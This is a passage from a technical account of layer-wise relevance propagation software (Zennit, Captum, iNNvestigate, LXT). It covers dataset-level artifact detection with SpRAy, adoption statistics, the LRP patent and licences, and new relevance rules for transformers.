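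In the same study, Pahde and colleagues tried six values of γ in each of four groups of layers in a VGG-13 network, with and without merging, for 2,592 combinations in all. The best combination depended on whether they measured faithfulness, how well the heatmap located the object, or how concise it was. All three measures favoured a high γ near the input, which supports the usual advice. Beyond that, the user, rather than the software, must decide which quality matters most.

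Newer architectures also need more than the VGG canonizer. ResNets add a layer's input back to its output, so Zennit temporarily replaces the addition with a module that can take a rule. In DenseNets, batch normalisation comes before the activation function and receives input from several earlier blocks, so it cannot simply merge with the layer before it. Pahde and colleagues found a way to swap the normalisation with the activation function and merge it into the following layer. Each new architecture may need similar work before LRP applies properly.

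### The comparison with Captum and iNNvestigate

Anders and colleagues consider iNNvestigate the closest alternative to Zennit. It also has ready-made combinations of rules but lacks canonizers. According to their 2026 paper, Captum, which like Zennit is a PyTorch library, supports only LRP-epsilon and doesn't let users define custom rules or assign different rules to different parts of a network.

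Captum's documentation contradicts this. According to its *LRP* page, users can set a rule on any layer through the `module.rule` attribute, and Captum otherwise uses a default for the layer type. Captum also has rules other than LRP-epsilon. The separate explanation package foxai imports a gamma rule from it, and a GitHub user discusses Captum's alpha1-beta0 rule.

That user also reports that Captum's rule departs from the published formula. It drops negative weights, whereas the formula drops negative products of weight and activation. For example, an activation of −1 and a weight of −2 make a positive contribution of 2, which Captum would leave out. The two give the same result where all activations are positive, as they are after a ReLU, but they can differ at the input layer.

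Zennit's advantage over Captum is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. Zennit has ready-made composites and canonizers, whereas a Captum user who wants something like `EpsilonGammaBox` has to assign the rules and restructure the network by hand. Captum offers many more methods outside the LRP family, including LIME and several based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory, so it is the better choice for comparing LRP with those methods.

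### From single heatmaps to a whole dataset

A heatmap explains only one prediction, and nobody can inspect a million of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. It aims to find Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model gives correct answers for a wrong reason. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

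LRP is fast enough to analyze whole datasets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that it produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with about 6 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients and 2 for occlusion.

SpRAy usually analyses one class at a time. It computes a heatmap for each image, often shrinks the heatmaps to save time, and links each one to the heatmaps most similar to it. The links form a graph, which SpRAy turns into a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − A, where A records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate groups in the graph.

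For example, if six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every pair inside a group linked and no links between the groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and about 4.56. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two loosely connected groups. Real data usually look like this, so analysts search for a few small eigenvalues followed by a gap. A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors for those small eigenvalues to assign each heatmap to a group.

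CoRelAy runs these steps as a pipeline, and the user can replace any of them. The published example computes eight eigenvalues and tries every number of clusters from 2 to 19. CoRelAy can save intermediate results, so the user can change the clustering without repeating the earlier steps. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that scikit-learn has similar pipelines, and CoRelAy uses some of scikit-learn's algorithms. CoRelAy adds a ready-made SpRAy procedure and produces output that ViRelAy can read.

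ViRelAy is a web application that shows the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, coloured by cluster. The user can select points to see the original images, their heatmaps, or the heatmaps laid over the images. The user can also save the selection as a link or a small file, so a colleague can open the same view.

To demonstrate the tools, Anders and colleagues repeated a known analysis of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of labelled photographs, using a Fisher vector classifier, a kind of image classifier that predates deep networks. On the map for the class "bird", the points formed one fairly even mass. The map for "horse" had several small clusters apart from the main one. In one of these small clusters, all the images they inspected had a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps put most of the relevance on the notice. The classifier had learned to recognise the source of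 the photographs as well as the horses. The other small clusters had slightly different notices.

Since researchers already knew about the notices, this shows that the tools can recover a known fault, which is easier than finding a new one. People also took the decisive steps of choosing the most informative map, opening the small clusters and recognising what the images shared. Anders, Müller and others had gone further in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which used an extended SpRAy to look for such faults in models trained on ImageNet. Because there were many classes to check, they ranked the classes by how cleanly a straight boundary could separate the clusters, a measure they called the tau score.

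### A test with planted marks

Anders and colleagues tested the tau score on faults they had planted. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and paired each class with the one before it to make ten two-class problems. For each problem, they trained a control network on clean images and another on images in which half of one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey box in the top left corner. They repeated this five times with different starting weights.

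In the test images, they put the box on every picture of the other class instead. A network that relied on the box should make more mistakes on these images, and the networks trained with the box were consistently less accurate than the controls. The networks had therefore learned to rely on the box in all ten problems.

The tau score detected the box less reliably. Anders and colleagues computed heatmaps with `EpsilonGammaBox` and clustered them with CoRelAy, expecting higher scores for the networks that had learned the box. The score rose considerably in only some of the problems. They say this matched their expectations, as they had already called the score only a weak indicator. Someone checking a model can therefore treat a high score as a reason to examine a class, but can't assume that a class with a low score is free of such artifacts.

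The conditions also favoured detection, because the box always had the same shape and position, and half the images in the class lacked it, which gave the clustering two groups to separate. A cue that appeared in every image of a class might produce no separate cluster, and one that moved around could be harder to group because SpRAy compares heatmaps by position. The test also didn't measure how often people using ViRelAy would have spotted the box, which they might have done even where the tau score stayed low.

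Moving the box to the other class exposed the fault every time, but only because the experimenters already knew what to move. SpRAy is useful earlier, when nobody yet suspects a copyright notice. Once an analyst has used it to find a suspicious feature, they can add the feature to other images or remove it and see whether the predictions change.

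## How far the software carried LRP into use

With Zennit, a researcher could adapt LRP to a new kind of network and search a whole dataset for suspicious features. The available evidence suggests most researchers who did so had close ties to LRP's inventors. Most of the studies that Anders and colleagues list as using their software share an author with that software. Captum is far more popular as a general tool. A patent complicates commercial use of LRP, and transformers, the networks behind modern language models, needed rules that neither iNNvestigate nor Zennit was designed around.

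### Stars and downloads

All three libraries are hosted on GitHub, where users can star a library to bookmark it or fork it to copy it into their own account. Zennit had 217 stars in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Zennit*. Ecosyste.ms counted about six times that number for iNNvestigate the same month and 24 times that number for Captum in May. The download figures for iNNvestigate also come from Ecosyste.ms, and those for Captum come from code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government listing.

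| Library | Project created | Stars, spring 2025 | Forks | Downloads in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | August 2019 | 5,198 | 516 | 228,803 (June 2025 or earlier) |
| iNNvestigate | December 2017 | 1,293 | 234 | 467 (around August 2025) |
| Zennit | November 2020 | 217 | 34 | no figure |

Captum had four times as many stars as iNNvestigate but about 490 times as many downloads. One reason is that people rarely remove a star when they stop using a program, so iNNvestigate's total still reflects the years when Keras was popular. By around August, iNNvestigate had gained only nine more stars, bringing its total to 1,302.

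Downloads are closer to current use, but many are automated. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations keep a complete copy of PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and their systems fetch every new release automatically. Automated tests can also install the same package many times a day. Captum's count is also higher because 51 other packages depend on it, and installing one of those can install Captum too. No package in the listing depends on iNNvestigate. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* warns against treating popularity as a sign of quality.

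None of these figures measures the use of LRP specifically. Captum offers many methods, and someone who installs it for Integrated Gradients counts the same as someone who wants LRP. The counts also exclude people who copy or rewrite the code. For example, a PyTorch project listed on Ecosyste.ms for explaining Alzheimer's diagnoses from brain scans contains a class called `InnvestigateModel`, although iNNvestigate itself runs only on Keras and TensorFlow.

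### Who used it

Anders and colleagues cite 16 works that used their software. At least twelve have one of Zennit's five authors as a co-author. Frederick Klauschen, who co-wrote the 2015 LRP paper with Müller, is first author on a thirteenth, a review of explainable AI in pathology. The table shows some of the 16.

| Work | Subject | Link to LRP's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation (2023) | Explaining predictions through concepts | Samek is a co-author |
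| Clinical gait analysis (2021) | Models that classify how patients walk | Lapuschkin is a co-author |
| Pathology review (2024) | Explainable AI for diagnosing disease from tissue | Klauschen co-wrote the 2015 LRP paper |
| SemanticLens (2025) | Understanding and checking large models | Lapuschkin is a co-author |
| ECG analysis (2024) | Models that read electrical recordings of the heart | No shared author |
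| Debiasing and artifact removal (2025) | Whether the two are related | No shared author |
| TF-LIME (2025) | Explaining models of time series | No shared author |

Even the ECG study has a link to the group. Its first author, Patrick Wagner, had worked with Samek and Müller on another of the 16 works, about explaining regression models. That leaves two works with no visible connection to the group. The list isn't a survey, and authors know their colleagues' papers best, so outsiders probably make up a larger share of Zennit's users than two in sixteen. Still, mentioning prominent outside users would strengthen a paper's case for its software.

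Within the group, Zennit served its purpose as a base for new methods. Concept relevance propagation, for example, builds directly on it. Ordinary LRP adds together the relevance that reaches a pixel through all the hidden neurons. Concept relevance propagation keeps only the relevance that passes through chosen neurons, such as those that respond to stripes, and follows it down to the input. If a stripe neuron holds 0.6 of the relevance for "zebra" and the other neurons in its layer hold 0.4, the method discards the 0.4 and shows which stripes in the image the 0.6 came from.

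Other projects used relevance to change networks instead of explaining them. One froze the neurons most relevant to an old skill to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses that skill while learning a new one. Another used relevance to help compress networks by storing their weights with fewer bits. Müller and his co-authors had hoped in 2007 that research would accumulate this way, but it happened largely among people who already worked together.

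LRP has been used more widely than these three tools. Shajalal, Denef and colleagues (2023) applied it to deep networks that assign patents to one or more technical categories. LRP scored the words in each patent, and the highest-scoring words fitted the predicted category. This match makes the output easier to read, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network, because a method that only picked out technical vocabulary would look just as convincing.

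*Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures* (2025) applies LRP to networks that label every pixel of an image, here to mark out polymers, pedestrians and lungs. The work was motivated by regulation in medicine and transport, where AI systems struggle to meet strict safety requirements. Because these networks give a separate answer for each pixel, rather than one for the whole image as a classifier does, a user must first decide which answers to explain.

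Both studies come from outside the group that built the tools, but neither is fully independent of the institutions behind LRP. Shajalal works at another Fraunhofer institute, and the U-Net paper is in Fraunhofer's publication archive. The climate scientists who built benchmarks to test LRP are a clearer example of outside interest.

Some outsiders also tried LRP and moved on. Hila Chefer and her co-authors used it in a well-known method for explaining transformers, published in 2021. The developers had already implemented LRP, but in Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch Implementation of Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* they recommend a successor that replaces it with something simpler. They describe the newer method as faster and applicable to any type of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different words.

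### The patent

A company that wants to build LRP into a product also has a patent application to consider. Fraunhofer and TU Berlin applied for a patent on relevance propagation on 20 March 2015, less than four months before the LRP paper appeared. *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2018), the published US application, lists five inventors: Müller, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Bach, who now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin. The two institutions are the applicants, so being an inventor does not by itself make Müller an owner.

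The first claim in the US application is broad. It covers a device that passes a score derived from a network's output backwards to the input, using some "distribution function" to divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons before it. Later claims are more specific and include formulas that match the rules in the toolboxes:

- One claim divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, and another adds the stabilising term ε·sign(t) to the denominator. Together they give LRP-epsilon.
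- A further claim weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. This is the alpha-beta family.
- Another requires the input scores to add up to within 5% of the starting relevance, which is a loose form of conservation.

The claims in the United States application also extend to video, sound, text and social networks, and to uses such as compressing the less relevant parts of an image more heavily. Patent offices often narrow claims before granting them, so the scope of the granted patents may differ. *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), published by the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, uses the name "Layer-wise relevance propagation" in its description, so its subject is clearly LRP.

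The European Patent Office granted the European patent on 28 July 2021 (*Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network*, 2021). Offices in Russia, Canada, South Korea, Japan, China and Brazil also granted patents between 2019 and 2023. For the United States, the record contains only the application. A European patent can last 20 years from filing, in this case until March 2035, but its owners must pay to keep it in force in each country after the grant. The European record does not show where they still pay. Patsnap, a commercial database, listed the Chinese patent as active in 2024.

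### What the software licences allow

The LRP Toolbox and iNNvestigate are released under two-clause BSD licences, and Zennit under the Lesser GPL, version 3 or later. All three allow commercial use. But these are primarily copyright licences, and copyright protects the code as written, while a patent protects the method. Someone who wrote an LRP program from scratch would need no copyright licence but might need permission under the patent. The same question arises for any other implementation of LRP, including Captum's.

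The licences treat patents differently. The BSD text does not mention them, and lawyers disagree about whether a patent owner who releases code under it implicitly permits people to run that code. Under version 3 of the Lesser GPL, through a clause taken from the main GPL, each contributor grants users a licence to the patents it holds that its version of the program would otherwise infringe. A contributor is a copyright holder who has authorised the release. Whether Zennit's users receive such a patent licence therefore depends largely on whether Fraunhofer or TU Berlin holds copyright in the code and agreed to publish it on those terms, because an individual programmer cannot license a patent that belongs to an employer.

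The plainest public statement about patent limits on using LRP comes from LXT, a later library that applies LRP to transformers. Its developers write in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* that the project has a three-clause BSD licence, "which means that LRP is a patented technology" that people may use free of charge only for personal and scientific purposes. The licence contains no such limit, so any limit has to come from the patent. The statement still deserves attention because Samek and Lapuschkin, two of the patent's five inventors, co-wrote the paper behind LXT.

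Elsewhere the patent is easy to miss, because it isn't mentioned in iNNvestigate's README, on PyPI's *Zennit* page, or in Fraunhofer HHI's own introduction to the method, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Fraunhofer was clearer in the licence for an unrelated program called TREND, where it put the heading "NO PATENT LICENSE" near the top and told users that they needed a patent licence as well as the software licence.

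The LRP libraries are open source by the standard of the 2007 paper, since their licences do not rule out commercial use. But a company that accepted LXT's statement would be in much the same position as if the licences did rule it out. It is not known how many companies have avoided the libraries for this reason. A short public statement from the two owners about which uses they permit would remove most of the uncertainty.

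### Why transformers needed new rules

According to the Canadian patent text, relevance propagation works for every neural network without loops. Transformers have no loops within a single pass, but Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that the older rules handle attention heads and LayerNorm badly. Müller is the fifth of the paper's six authors.

LayerNorm keeps the numbers inside a transformer at a steady scale. It takes a list of values, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation s:

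yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / s

The values 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. The values 6 and 2 also become 1 and −1. Because doubling the input changes nothing, the output has no slope in that direction, and input × gradient must add up to zero across the layer. However much relevance arrives from above, the positive and negative scores below cancel out, and conservation fails completely. (Real networks add a tiny constant to the divisor, so a trace survives.)

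Ali and colleagues treat the divisor, s, as a fixed number during the backward pass. In the example, s stays at 1, and the first output is half the first input minus half the second. The inputs then receive 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

Attention raises a different difficulty. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To update one token, an attention head gives every token it can draw on a weight pᵢ, multiplies it by a value vᵢ computed from the same token, and adds up the results:

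output = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

The attention weight and the value it multiplies both depend on the input, whereas the weights in an ordinary layer are fixed after training. Suppose a token has attention weight 0.5 and value 4, so it contributes 2. Input × gradient assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, for a total of 4 instead of 2. Ali and colleagues again hold one factor fixed, this time the attention weight, and assign all the relevance to the value. The total is then correct, but a word gets no credit for directing the model's attention to another word.

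*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value it multiplies. The method then traces the weight's share back to the words that determined it. In the paper's tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives. It also gives scores for neurons inside the model in a single backward pass. Samek and Lapuschkin are among the paper's seven authors, but Müller is not.

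### LXT and recent work on language models

Zennit can attach rules only to PyTorch modules, but much of an attention head's computation is usually multiplication and addition written directly in the code. LXT gets around this in two ways, described on the PyPI page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*. Its original version replaces individual operations with versions that compute the normal result on the forward pass and relevance on the backward pass. The developers acknowledge that Zennit heavily inspired this code, and the two can be used together.

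The faster version, which they now recommend, temporarily replaces parts of the model's code so that PyTorch's ordinary gradient computation produces the modified gradient that LRP needs. Multiplying that gradient by the activations at any layer gives the relevance at that layer. iNNvestigate built LRP around a gradient in the same way, and this version extends the technique to a new architecture.

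Version 2.1 of LXT supports LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, though not all equally well. For Qwen 3, the developers warn that the first token receives too much relevance. For GPT-2, they advise contrastive explanations, which show why the model preferred one answer to another rather than why it gave a single answer a high score. LXT needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models available only through a website or programming interface.

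Leila Arras and colleagues, who introduced the faster version, tested such explanations in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025). They used grammar as the known answer. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are old", the verb must agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. The procedure has three steps:

1. The language model scores both forms of the verb, here "are" and "is", and the researchers take the difference.
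2. Each attribution method divides that difference among the words of the sentence.
3. The researchers measure, among other things, how much of the positive relevance falls on the verb's subject.

OpenTrain's listing of the results and code for *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* gives prediction accuracies of 96.9% for BERT-base, 97.4% for BERT-large and 91.9% for the small GPT-2. These figures matter because this test, like the climate scientists' benchmarks, relies on the model solving the task in the expected way. If a model picks the right verb because of another plural word nearby, a faithful method should highlight that word, but the test would count this as an error.

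LXT has about as large a following as Zennit. OpenTrain listed it with 239 stars and 29 forks in June 2026, and its code had last changed in July 2025. Like the earlier tools, LXT's faster version depends on outside code that changes often. It replaces parts of the models in Hugging Face's `transformers` library, and the developers tested LXT 2.1 with one release of that library, 4.52.4. When Hugging Face rewrites a model, someone has to check that LXT's replacements still work.
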